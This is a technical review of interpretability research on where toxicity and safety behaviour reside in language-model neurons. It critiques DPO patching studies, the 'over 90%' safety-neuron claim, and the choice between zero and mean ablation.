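A set with half of a model's neurons ought to reproduce much of what training did, so the patching result says little unless the selection adds something. And the selection has a problem. Because DPO hardly changes the value vectors, the formula for Δᵢ is approximately

Δᵢ ≈ (mᵢ before − mᵢ after) × (vᵢ · W / ‖W‖).

This is positive only when the activation moved in the direction that reduces toxicity. The four groups contain only neurons that shifted that way, so their shifts would match how their value vectors line up with the probe regardless of what DPO had done. Yang and colleagues present this pattern as a finding.

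Across all neurons, the pattern nearly vanishes. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004 in the four models, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts "largely random". Random shifts would be favourable in about half the neurons and unfavourable in the rest. In a model with as many negative activations as positive ones, they would also produce four groups of similar size, much like those in Llama. Patching only the favourable half might then reduce toxicity even if the training had nothing to do with toxicity. Yang and colleagues found that patching the unfavourable half raises toxicity, but random shifts could produce that result too. A good control would fine-tune the same model on something unrelated, select neurons by the sign of Δᵢ and patch them.

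The shifts are "random" only in relation to the probe, and they may still be very repeatable. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports that the weight changes from preference training on Llama-3.2-3B were almost identical across three random seeds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 for harmlessness. Repeating DPO on the same data would therefore probably give similar groups, but using different data might not.

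The comparison between the two accounts is also uneven. Yang and colleagues used the same 1,199 prompts to choose the four groups, set the patched values and score the results, and they describe no separate test set. However, they chose the toxic neurons using only the probe and the value vectors. Any advantage from choosing and testing on the same data therefore favors the distributed account.

The probe is a single direction from the last layer, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain why the measured changes are largest in late layers. The probe may also be a poor measure of how much each neuron matters. In the first version of the paper, the toxic neurons whose positive activations fell accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction along the probe. However, patching the 36 toxic neurons with positive activations produced 18% of DPO's effect on the toxicity score.

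For most neurons, even the label "towards toxicity" depends on the choice of direction. Yang and colleagues extracted three directions from GPT-2's 128 toxic value vectors, corresponding roughly to swearing, mild insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons reduced toxicity along one direction while increasing it along another. If each sign were independently random, with positive and negative equally likely, we would expect 75%, because all three signs would agree a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not form coherent groups this way and kept the single probe. A less generous reading is that, for most neurons, the grouping reflects the probe more than any role in toxicity.

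*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained probes for Gemma-3-1B on different sets of 500 comments, and these probes had low cosine similarity with one another. Yang's probes should be more stable because they come from a dataset of more than 500,000 comments. But many value vectors are close to perpendicular to any given probe, so a small change in the probe could move them from one group to another.

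PPLM used GPT-2's probe to write the rejected continuations in the training data, so DPO taught the model to avoid text produced by pushing along the probe's direction. That makes it less surprising that the direction captures much of what DPO changed. Preference pairs written by people would make a fairer test.

### Evidence that does not depend on the groups

The best evidence for the distributed account comes from an experiment that does not use activations after DPO. Yang and colleagues slightly changed the activations of a fraction of the neurons, each in the direction that reduces toxicity according to the probe. Changing 55% of neurons by 1% lowered toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, which matches or beats DPO in every model. The score for overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama. The method worked nearly as well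 when they replaced the probe with the difference between the average vector of five toxic words and that of five friendly words.

Many tiny changes are therefore enough to make a model much less toxic, but their effects don't simply add up. In all four models, changing 50% of neurons by 5% reduced toxicity less than changing 55% by 1%. If each neuron contributed independently, the 5% change should have had over four times the effect of the 1% change. Yang and colleagues also appear to have picked the settings that compared best with DPO on the same prompts they used for scoring.

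A much simpler intervention does nearly as well in some models. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe from the last layer's residual stream at every token, using a multiple meant to preserve text quality. This reproduced between 50% and 94% of DPO's effect without selecting any neurons. In Gemma the score was 0.260, the same as after patching about 124,000 neurons. The subtraction happens after all the MLP layers have run, so it can't show how DPO produces the shift along the probe direction, but it suggests that the shift matters more than which neurons produce it.

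*MetaSteer* (2026), a study of steering, gives a reason to expect this. A model's preference for one next token over another depends on the dot product of its final hidden state with a fixed vector for that pair, so training the model to prefer the first token pushes the hidden state along that vector. If the vectors for different pairs are similar, DPO would act roughly like adding one constant direction. *MetaSteer* notes that the mathematics doesn't guarantee this similarity, but it seems plausible for toxicity, where the rejected tokens are often insults, and it fits the consistent shift that Lee and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

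### Later work

*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) extends part of the argument to Qwen3, a newer family of models. Multiplying the positive activations of toxic neurons by ten quickly raised toxicity, while doing the same to the neurons pointing furthest from the probe lowered it. The value vectors of this second group promoted toxic tokens when reversed, as Yang and colleagues had found. The paper concludes that a model could rebuild toxic content from non-toxic vectors even after the toxic ones were removed. This is almost certainly possible algebraically, because an MLP layer has more value vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. It is harder to establish whether models do this in practice, and a tenfold amplification is far from normal operation.

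Other researchers still look for toxicity in specific neurons. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) compared activations on toxic and neutral prompts in five models, then scaled down the neurons it found or edited their weights. *Whispering Experts* (2024) selected neurons by how well they distinguish toxic text. Setting them to zero reduced toxicity at first, but beyond about 2,000 neurons it made the text more toxic and less fluent. Halving their activations kept reducing toxicity up to about 4,000 neurons. These methods can reduce toxicity, but they don't show how DPO does it, since there may be several ways to make the same model less toxic.

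The wide spread of changes may also come more from DPO than from toxicity. Lee and colleagues suggested that it results from DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this idea some support. Its method also learns from preference pairs, but it changes the model's internal representations directly and works token by token. It changed the weights more than the methods it was compared with, and the largest changes were to the key and value vectors most and least aligned with toxic directions. The size of a weight change doesn't show how much it contributes to the result, so the next step would be to repeat Yang and colleagues' patching experiment on a model trained this way. If the neurons at the two extremes reproduced most of the drop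 in toxicity, the small share that Yang and colleagues found would be specific to DPO.

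## What does it show that changing about 5% of neurons restores safe behaviour?

Copying a safety-trained model's activations into about 5% of an earlier model's MLP neurons gives the earlier model most of the benefit of the training. Chen and colleagues put the benefit at over 90%. Measured as a share of the training's effect, it averages about 83% over four sets of test prompts and is about three quarters on HarmBench, one of the four. The 256 toxic neurons in Yang and colleagues' experiments reproduced far less, at most 24% of DPO's effect. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues chose neurons by their value vectors, whereas Chen and colleagues chose them by how much training changed their activations. However, Chen and colleagues' training method could change only MLP neurons, so the 5% figure may not hold for models trained in the usual way.

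### Choosing the neurons

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on 110,046 chatbot conversations, then ran DPO on 42,537 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF-Harmless. In that dataset, people try to provoke harmful answers and say which of two is more harmful. This gave them a base version, a fine-tuned version and a DPO version of each model.

To choose the neurons, they took 200 prompts from HH-RLHF-Harmless and had the fine-tuned model answer each in up to 256 tokens. They then ran both the fine-tuned model and the DPO model on this text and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answers, about 40,000 tokens in all. A neuron's change score is the root mean square difference between the two models:

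Sᵢ = √[ (1/T) Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − bᵢ(t))² ]

Here aᵢ(t) is the activation of neuron i at token t in the fine-tuned model, bᵢ(t) is its activation in the DPO model, and T is the number of tokens. Both models process the same words, so the score can't reflect a difference in the text they generated.

A neuron that differs by 0.1 at every token gets the same score, 0.1, as one that differs by 1 at one token in a hundred. The score doesn't depend on whether the activation rose or fell. It also doesn't depend on the value vector, so a neuron that adds little to the residual stream can rank above one that adds a lot.

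Chen and colleagues labelled the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores as safety neurons. The score measures only change, so the neurons' link to safety comes from the training data and the prompts. In Llama-2, Chen and colleagues found that the top neurons promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, none of them related to safety. Lee and colleagues' toxic neurons, in contrast, promoted recognisable insults.

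### Patching at every token

Most earlier patching studies measured the effect on only a few tokens of output, but it may take several sentences to tell whether an answer is harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore copied the safety neurons' activations from the DPO model into the fine-tuned model and the base model at every token of the answer, for up to 128 tokens.

They scored the answers to 200 prompts from each of four test sets. Beavertails and RedTeam contain questions that tend to provoke harmful answers, HarmBench contains harmful requests in seven categories, and JailbreakLLMs contains prompts that people wrote to get around safety training. They chose the neurons using prompts from outside these sets, which avoids choosing and testing on the same data.

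Patching made both the base and fine-tuned models safer on all four test sets and did little damage to their ability to predict text. In the fine-tuned models, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.1, no more than DPO added. The lower cost scores are therefore unlikely to come from the models producing incoherent text.

### Recomputing the 90%

There are two ways to turn the cost scores into a percentage, and they can give quite different answers. On Beavertails, the fine-tuned Gemma-7B scores −8.2, patching lowers this to −12.6, and the DPO model scores −13.6. Dividing −12.6 by −13.6 gives 93%. But by this method the fine-tuned model gets 60% before any patching, because it is already fairly safe. The share of effect removes that head start:

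(−12.6 − (−8.2)) / (−13.6 − (−8.2)) = −4.4 / −5.4 = 81%

The table applies both calculations to the fine-tuned models.

| Test set and model | Before patching | After patching | DPO | Ratio of scores | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beavertails, Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 102% |
| Beavertails, Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 99% | 97% |
| Beavertails, Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 93% | 81% |
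| HarmBench, Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 73% | 81% |
| HarmBench, Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 70% | 82% |
| HarmBench, Gemma-7B | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 68% | 71% |

The ratio exceeds 90% for every model on Beavertails, which may be where the claim came from. On HarmBench, the ratio is lower than the share of effect because the fine-tuned models start above zero. A ratio depends on where zero falls on the scorer's scale, so it can be too high or too low. The shares on RedTeam are 104% for Llama-2, 87% for Mistral and 67% for Gemma, and those on JailbreakLLMs range from 74% to 80%. The average share over all 12 combinations of model and test set is 84%, and only three shares exceed 90%.

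The study appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, with an abstract that still reports over 90% "across various red-teaming benchmarks". According to a summary of that version, Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, it uses the same formula as the share of effect and adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B. The summary gives these shares for the fine-tuned models:

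| Model | Beavertails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 101% | 101% | 76% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | 96% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83% | 81% | 68% | 83% |

The average is 83%, almost the same as before. "Over 90%" is a fair description of the average on Beavertails, but too high for the other three test sets. Individual results changed more between versions than the average did. Gemma's share on Beavertails rose from 81% to 96%, while Mistral's fell from 97% to 90%, so a gap of 10 points between two models probably means little.

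Patching the base models recovered less. In the earlier version, it gave 63% to 67% of the full effect on Beavertails, and only 46% for Gemma on HarmBench. Mistral was an exception, with 132% on HarmBench. Supervised fine-tuning had made Mistral less safe on those prompts, raising its score from −1.1 to 3.7. The patched base model had not gone through that stage, which may be why it ended up safer than the DPO model.

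Part of the base models' lower share comes from how Chen and colleagues chose the neurons. When they chose neurons by comparing Llama-2's DPO model with the base model instead of the fine-tuned one, the base model's share on Beavertails rose from 67% to 90%, and the fine-tuned model's share fell from 102% to 84%. They say this choice doesn't fundamentally affect the method, and both sets of neurons do work. But which 20,000 neurons work best depends on the model that receives the patch.

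The 83% figure is based on average cost scores, so it doesn't mean that 83% of harmful answers disappeared. Scores vary widely. One answer suggesting pranks on a person with dementia scored 23.4, and one refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. The average can fall because harmful answers become refusals, or because answers that were already safe become firmer. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between the cost scores and GPT-4's ratings of the same answers, where higher ratings mean safer answers. That supports the score as a measure of safety, but a count of harmful answers would be easier to interpret.

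### What the random control rules out

Chen and colleagues also patched 20,000 randomly chosen neurons as a matched control and found no effect on safety. A t-test comparing the cost scores gave p-values between 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁸. These values make it very unlikely that the difference was due to chance, but they don't measure its size.

The control shows that copying just any 20,000 neurons in those layers doesn't restore safe behaviour, but not whether the safety neurons are special for any reason beyond having changed more. About 94% of Llama-2's neurons have lower change scores than every neuron in the safety set, so copying a random set mostly replaces activations with nearly identical ones. A stricter control would change other neurons by the same total amount. An arbitrary disturbance seems unlikely to make a model refuse politely, but the experiment doesn't test this.

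Chen and colleagues also patched successive blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect faded quickly. They conclude that only neurons with high change scores have a significant causal effect on the output. This is true of the effect of patching, but again, a neuron can be essential to refusals even if DPO doesn't change its activation. Patching that neuron would do nothing, because its activation would be the same in both models.

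This may also explain why two other selection methods, pruning (used by Wei and colleagues) and SN-Tune (from Zhao and colleagues), did poorly in the published version. According to Papernotes, the neurons these methods selected typically had shares between −10% and 30% when patched. Both methods look for components whose removal breaks refusals, and such components may have worked much the same way before DPO. The low shares therefore suggest that the neurons a model needs in order to refuse are often different from the ones DPO changes most, and they don't discredit the earlier sets.

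Safety neurons differ much less from random neurons when used to predict harmful answers than when patched. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on activations at the last token of each Beavertails prompt to predict whether the answer would be harmful, then tested it on other datasets. It averaged 79.4% accuracy with 1,500 safety neurons, compared with 78.8% with random neurons from the same layers. Always guessing the more common label would give about 61.5%. The gap was wider with 150 neurons, at 77.8% against 75.0%. Many neurons apparently carry information about whether the answer will be harmful, even though patching most of them has no effect.

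### What the patch copies from the trained model

The patched activations come from the DPO model, which already refuses harmful requests, and they vary with the prompt and the answer so far. Like the copied neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, they depend on what earlier layers computed. Most safety neurons in Llama-2 and Mistral are in deep layers, so the patch could be copying a refusal signal that other parts of the DPO model had already computed.

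The experiment shows that these activations are enough to make another model much safer, but not that the 20,000 neurons compute on their own which requests to refuse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model that is already aligned, and that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how.

### The adapter

How Chen and colleagues trained their models may matter even more for the 5% figure. They kept the models' own weights fixed and trained only an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters. Their adapter, a type called (IA)³, had one number for each MLP neuron and multiplied the neuron's activation by it. In Llama-2-7B, these numbers amount to about 0.005% of the model's parameters.

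The adapter keeps key and value vectors the same, so the same neuron can be compared across the three versions of a model. But it also limits where training can change the model. Attention weights couldn't change at all, and patching every MLP neuron at every position would reproduce the DPO model exactly. The study therefore measures how concentrated the effect is among MLP neurons. It can't show that safety training would work mainly through MLP neurons if it could change all the weights.

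Chen and colleagues also conclude that safety neurons already exist in base models and that safety training makes use of them. Training with this adapter could do little else, because the adapter only turns existing neurons up or down, but that didn't guarantee it would work so well. On Beavertails, Llama-2's score fell from 2.2 as a base model to −11.8 after DPO, while Meta's own chat version scores −14.0. Rescaling existing neurons thus achieved 87% of the improvement in Meta's version, which is good evidence that a base model already contains most of what it needs to give safe answers.

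Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They note that Lee and colleagues found little change in the weights of toxic neurons after DPO, which gives some hope that the result would carry over. But Lee and colleagues also argue that tiny changes to many weights add up to a large effect, so small changes in each weight offer little reassurance.

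Full fine-tuning could raise or lower the number of neurons needed. It might move part of the effect into attention, and patching 20,000 MLP neurons might then recover less. It could also change what a neuron responds to, which (IA)³ can't do, and so might achieve the same result with fewer neurons.

The adapter would also allow a stricter test, in which researchers copy only the 20,000 multipliers, and no activations, from the DPO model into the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model became about as safe as the patched model, the DPO model's processing of the prompt could not explain this. That would be much stronger evidence that changing these neurons is enough to restore safe behaviour.

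### Different seeds and different data

Chen and colleagues repeated the whole training process with five random seeds. The sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, and the correlations between the neurons' rankings were above 0.95. The set is therefore highly reproducible when the base model, data and method stay the same.

The adapter probably contributes to this. Its multipliers normally all start at 1, so a new seed mainly changes the order of the training examples. The change score is also higher for neurons that are usually very active, because multiplying by 1.1 changes an activation of 2 by 0.2 but an activation of 0.2 by only 0.02. If the same neurons are highly active in every run, they will tend to rank highly each time.

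Changing the data is a harder test of the selection method than changing the seed. Chen and colleagues ran their method on prompts about safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and found that neurons chosen on safety prompts worked best. Similar kinds of prompts gave sets with similar effects. But *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) found that "safety regions", the parts of a model that various methods identify as responsible for safety, overlapped poorly across datasets, and that the overlaps did not converge. This doesn't contradict the 95% figure, which comes from changing the seed and keeping the data, but it makes it risky to treat one set of 20,000 neurons as the model's definitive safety neurons.

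### Neurons shared with helpfulness

The safety neurons are not specific to safety. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on seven datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked the neurons by change score for each. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, while those for reasoning and information extraction were much less so. This difference suggests that the method doesn't simply pick the most active neurons whatever the training, although it could also arise because different prompts activate different neurons.

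The safety set and the helpfulness set shared about 15,000 neurons, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama-2 would share only about 1,100. Chen and colleagues then swapped the activations of the shared neurons between a model trained with DPO for safety and one trained with DPO for helpfulness. The table shows the changes in the cost and helpfulness scores. A positive change in cost means the answers became less safe.

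| Model | Helpfulness activations in the safety model | Safety activations in the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Cost +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | Cost −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Cost +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | Cost −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Cost +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | Cost −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

In Llama-2 and Mistral, putting helpfulness activations into the safety model removed all the safety that DPO had added (9.4 and 5.9 points on Beavertails). In Gemma, it removed about half. Papernotes reports the same pattern for Llama-2 and Mistral in the published version.

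Chen and colleagues use this to explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training. On their account, safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons, so improving one harms the other. The swap shows that the shared neurons affect both scores, but it is weaker evidence that the two goals conflict. Putting in the helpfulness activations also removes the safety activations, and that alone could make the model less safe. Patching in activations from the fine-tuned model, which had neither kind of DPO, would distinguish the two explanations. If safety fell by the same amount, undoing the safety training would be enough to explain the loss, without any conflict with helpfulness.

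The helpfulness scores also come from answers to Beavertails questions, many of which ask for something harmful. A refusal may therefore score as unhelpful even when it is right. Even so, giving the helpfulness model safety activations lowered its helpfulness score by only 1.1 to 3.5 points. To find out whether these activations really make the model less helpful, researchers would need to repeat the swap and score answers to harmless requests.

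## How much does the result depend on the value that replaces a neuron?

Whether a set of neurons looks essential or irrelevant can depend on the replacement value. In their patching experiments, Chen and colleagues took the replacement activations from a second model. Studies that remove safety neurons usually set their activations to zero instead, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites several that zeroed between 0.2% and 3% of neurons.

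Some neurons have a large activation on almost every prompt, so setting them to zero is not a neutral change. A neuron with an activation always near 2 adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the prompt, and later layers were trained with that constant present. Zeroing the neuron removes the constant along with any information the neuron carries about the prompt. If the constant is large, this can exaggerate the neuron's importance for refusals or toxic text. Zeroing gives much the same result as holding the neuron at its average activation when that average is close to zero.

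### The replacement values

Let m(x) be a neuron's activation on input x, and let D be a reference set of inputs. The main methods replace m(x) with these values:

| Method | Replacement value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The neuron is off |
| Mean | E[m(x′)], with x′ from D | The neuron's average over D |
| Resample | m(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | Its activation on an unrelated input |
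| Counterfactual | m(π(x)) | Its activation on π(x), a version of x without the feature under study |
| Counterfactual mean | E[m(π(x′))], with x′ from D | Its average over such altered inputs |
| Optimal | a* = argminₐ E[L(f(x; a), f(x))] | The constant that changes the model's output least |

In the last row, f(x) is the model's normal output, f(x; a) is its output with the neuron held at the value a, and L measures the difference between them.

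For refusals, a counterfactual for "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" might be "How do I paint my neighbour's fence?" The two prompts share most of their words, so a neuron's activation from the second fits well with the rest of the model's activity on the first. But that activation also keeps some information about the original prompt, so using it as the replacement isn't a full ablation. Good pairs are also hard to write for open-ended behaviour such as toxic text.

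Li and Janson (2024) proposed the optimal constant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and explained what can go wrong with other replacement values. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but it can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage can be mistaken for evidence that the neuron is important.

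No replacement value that is independent of the input does less damage on average than the optimal constant. A value drawn at random does the average damage of the constants it might take, which can't be less than the damage done by the best of them. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

### What zeroing adds

Suppose a neuron's activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a constant c replaces it, the expected squared change is

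E[(m − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its mean μ, so the expected squared change in the activation is its variance, σ². Zero ablation gives σ² + μ². Resampling gives 2σ², because the old and new values vary independently. Only the variation in an activation can carry information about the prompt, so the extra μ² under zero ablation comes entirely from removing the constant mean.

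If a neuron's activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, the expected squared change is 0.04 + 4 = 4.04 under zeroing and 0.04 under mean ablation. The change is 101 times as large under zeroing, even though both methods remove the same information by replacing the activation with a constant.

If 100 such neurons vary independently and each adds 0.1 times its activation to the refusal direction, zeroing them all shifts the total along that direction by about 100 × 0.1 × 2 = 20 on every prompt. Under mean ablation, the changes partly cancel, so the typical shift is √100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The gap widens as the set grows, because the shift from zeroing is proportional to the number of neurons, while the typical shift from mean ablation is proportional to its square root.

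This example is close to the worst case. If the neurons' weights had random signs, their constants would typically add up to about 2 instead of 20. If all 100 activations rose and fell together, mean ablation would typically cause a shift of 2 instead of 0.2. With either change alone, the sum of the constants would still be about ten times the typical shift from mean ablation.

For neurons in one layer, zeroing has the same effect as mean ablation followed by subtracting a fixed vector, μ₁v₁ + μ₂v₂ + …, from the residual stream, where the μ's are the neurons' mean activations and the v's are their value vectors. Amjad, Liu and Geiger make a similar point about simpler networks in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), where holding a neuron at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the next layer's biases. So zeroing a set of neurons is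 partly a steering experiment, like subtracting the toxicity probe. If the fixed vector points along the refusal direction, zeroing can reduce refusals even if none of the neurons responds differently to harmful and harmless requests. Running both zeroing and mean ablation on the same neurons separates the effect of subtracting the fixed vector from the effect of removing the neurons' variation across inputs.

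Zeroing a neuron and replacing its activation with the mean have nearly the same effect when the mean μ is small compared with the standard deviation σ. The mean squared change in activation from zeroing is 1 + (μ/σ)² times that from mean ablation. This ratio is 1.01 for a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It is also about 1.01 for a neuron whose activation is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest. A neuron that responds only to slurs, for example, should therefore give similar results with either method.

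### A mean over the wrong prompts

Mean ablation can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a safety neuron's activation is about 2 on harmful requests, again with a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 0 on harmless ones. If the reference set contains only harmful requests, mean ablation replaces values near 2 with 2. The model keeps refusing, and the neuron looks irrelevant even though its activation separates the two kinds of request. Using the mean over harmless requests would replace the activation with 0 and remove the signal, while using the mean over an even mixture would replace it with 1 and remove half the signal.

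On harmful requests, this neuron has the same mean and standard deviation as the one in the earlier example, so zeroing again disturbs it 101 times as much as mean ablation over those requests. This time, though, the larger disturbance is the right one. The two cases differ in what the neuron does on harmless requests. If its average activation is μ_H on harmful requests and μ_B on harmless ones, then

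μ_H = μ_B + (μ_H − μ_B)

Zeroing a neuron removes all of μ_H on average, but only the difference μ_H − μ_B is related to harmfulness. If μ_B is 0, zeroing removes exactly that difference. If μ_H is 2 and μ_B is 1.9, 95% of what zeroing removes is also present on harmless requests.

Optimal ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with the constant that changes the model's output least, can have the same problem. If the model refuses every prompt in the test set, that constant will be one that keeps it refusing. The constant therefore has to be chosen using a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

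The right reference set depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Does the neuron help the model recognise harmful requests? | Mean over harmless requests of similar length and format |
| Does it help the model distinguish between harmful requests? | Mean over harmful requests |
| Does it promote toxic text on provocative prompts? | Mean over non-toxic continuations |
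| Did safety training work by changing its average activity? | Its average activation in the other model, before or after training |
| Can the model do without the neuron altogether? | Zero |

The replacement value can also depend on token position. In a chat model, the last few tokens before the answer are often the same formatting tokens in every conversation, and a neuron's typical activation there may be very different from its average over the request. Li and Janson average over 20,000 prompts separately at each position, but they pool the latest positions because few prompts reach them and an average there can depend heavily on individual prompts. When they zero a component, they leave the first position unchanged because it holds the same token in every input, so there is no information to remove, and attention heads may still rely on it.

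### Comparisons in language models

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated each attention head and each whole MLP block in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their definition, spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the damage from zeroing and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation.

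The difference between zero and mean ablation was smaller on average, with zeroing doing 44% more damage (0.0584 versus 0.0405). The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the optimal constant. This matters for methods that use zeroing to choose neurons as well as to test them.

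These results come from attention heads and MLP blocks and may not carry over to single neurons. Optimal ablation could also understate the importance of a large set of neurons. Fitting a constant for each of 20,000 neurons resembles training 20,000 bias terms, and some of those constants might compensate for the missing neurons instead of just replacing their activations.

Zeroing can also make a set look less sufficient when researchers keep the set and remove everything else. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) pruned GPT-2 small to the parts it needed to predict the last letter of three-letter acronyms. Replacing the removed parts with zeros let the model shrink by only about 20% before its accuracy collapsed. Replacing them with means let it shrink by 33% and keep 100% accuracy, using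 just two attention heads and all the MLP blocks. The paper suggests that zeroing is more likely to give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive. Zeroing therefore tends to make the required set look too large in strict tests of sufficiency, and to make a small safety set look too important in tests that remove it.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) found much smaller differences. It studied attention neurons, the individual numbers an attention head computes before its output matrix, and also tested replacing each neuron with its most common activation (its "peak"). Randomly chosen neurons were removed in steps of 10%. With half removed, Mistral-7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling activations from random or generated text lowered it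 to between 18% and 27%.

The three constants probably gave similar results because most attention neurons have an average near zero, as the variance formula would predict. That is reassuring for attention neurons but less so for MLP neurons, which Pochinkov and colleagues left out because the activation function makes their values harder to analyse. The neurons were also selected at random, whereas a method that looks for important neurons may favour those with large averages, for which the choice of constant would matter most.

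### Evidence in favour of zeroing

Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed feature maps (grids of units that apply the same filter across an image) from networks trained to classify small photographs. Setting the maps to their means did significantly more damage than zeroing them.

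This doesn't contradict the variance formula, which measures how far an activation moves, not how much the output changes. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant if damage is measured by squared error and the rest of the model responds linearly, but real networks are far from linear. The units in Morcos and colleagues' networks output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so for many of them zero may be the usual sign that a feature is absent, while the mean could signal that the feature is weakly present everywhere.

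Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the result in general. In their image classifiers, which replacement value worked better depended on the activation function, the layer, the order of removal and the method used to prevent overfitting. Zeroing did better in some networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training. Li and Janson's reason to expect this is that dropout trains a network to treat zero as a sign that a unit carries no information.

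*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) offers the closest comparison to safety neurons. It studies reward models, which score answers so that other models can be trained to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Tanwar and Atanasova trained six small language models as reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random seeds each. They then ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data and measured how often the model still gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred (50% by chance).

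They chose zeroing because its results were more stable. The variance they report across seeds was at most 4.6 with zeroing, but between 3.3 and 42.7 with mean ablation. However, accuracy after zeroing was within three points of 50% in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and training goal, so the results may be stable because zeroing consistently breaks the model.

The two methods also led to opposite conclusions about some neurons. In five of the six harmlessness models, accuracy averaged 58.5% after zeroing and 72.8% after mean ablation. Accuracy before ablation, measured on a separate set of examples, was about 71.8%. Zeroing therefore makes these neurons look essential, while mean ablation suggests that constants could replace them. In the sixth model, accuracy was higher after zeroing (49.2%) than after mean ablation (22.1%). Across all 18 combinations, mean ablation left accuracy higher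 in nine and lower in nine.

Some of the mean-ablation figures are strange. One model trained for both goals fell to 6.7%, even though losing information should push a choice between two answers towards 50%. Counting tied scores as errors could explain this, as could a fault in the experiment. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, though it gives good reason to think that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion.

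Tanwar and Atanasova's selection method also suits zeroing unusually well. They ranked neurons by average activation, so the top neurons tend to have the largest μ². They found that this ranking picked out more influential neurons than a change score similar to Chen and colleagues'. But the test used zeroing, so their ranking would have had an advantage even if its neurons carried no more information about the answers.

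### When zeroing inflates a claim about refusal or toxicity

Zeroing neurons inflates a localisation claim when their average activations are large on both harmless and harmful prompts, and the resulting constant contributions add up along the direction that controls the behaviour. Zeroing should distort the result little when those averages are near zero or the contributions cancel out. It is also the right way to test whether a model can work without the neurons, as in pruning. But a model can depend on a neuron's constant contribution without using that neuron to recognise harmful requests.

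A search found no study that directly compares zero and mean ablation on refusal or toxicity neurons in a text-generating model. The closest result for toxicity comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that zeroing GPT-2's toxic neurons had almost the same effect as setting them to their average activations in the DPO-trained model. Using the trained model's averages isn't ordinary mean ablation, but the close match suggests that zeroing did not greatly exaggerate the neurons' importance.

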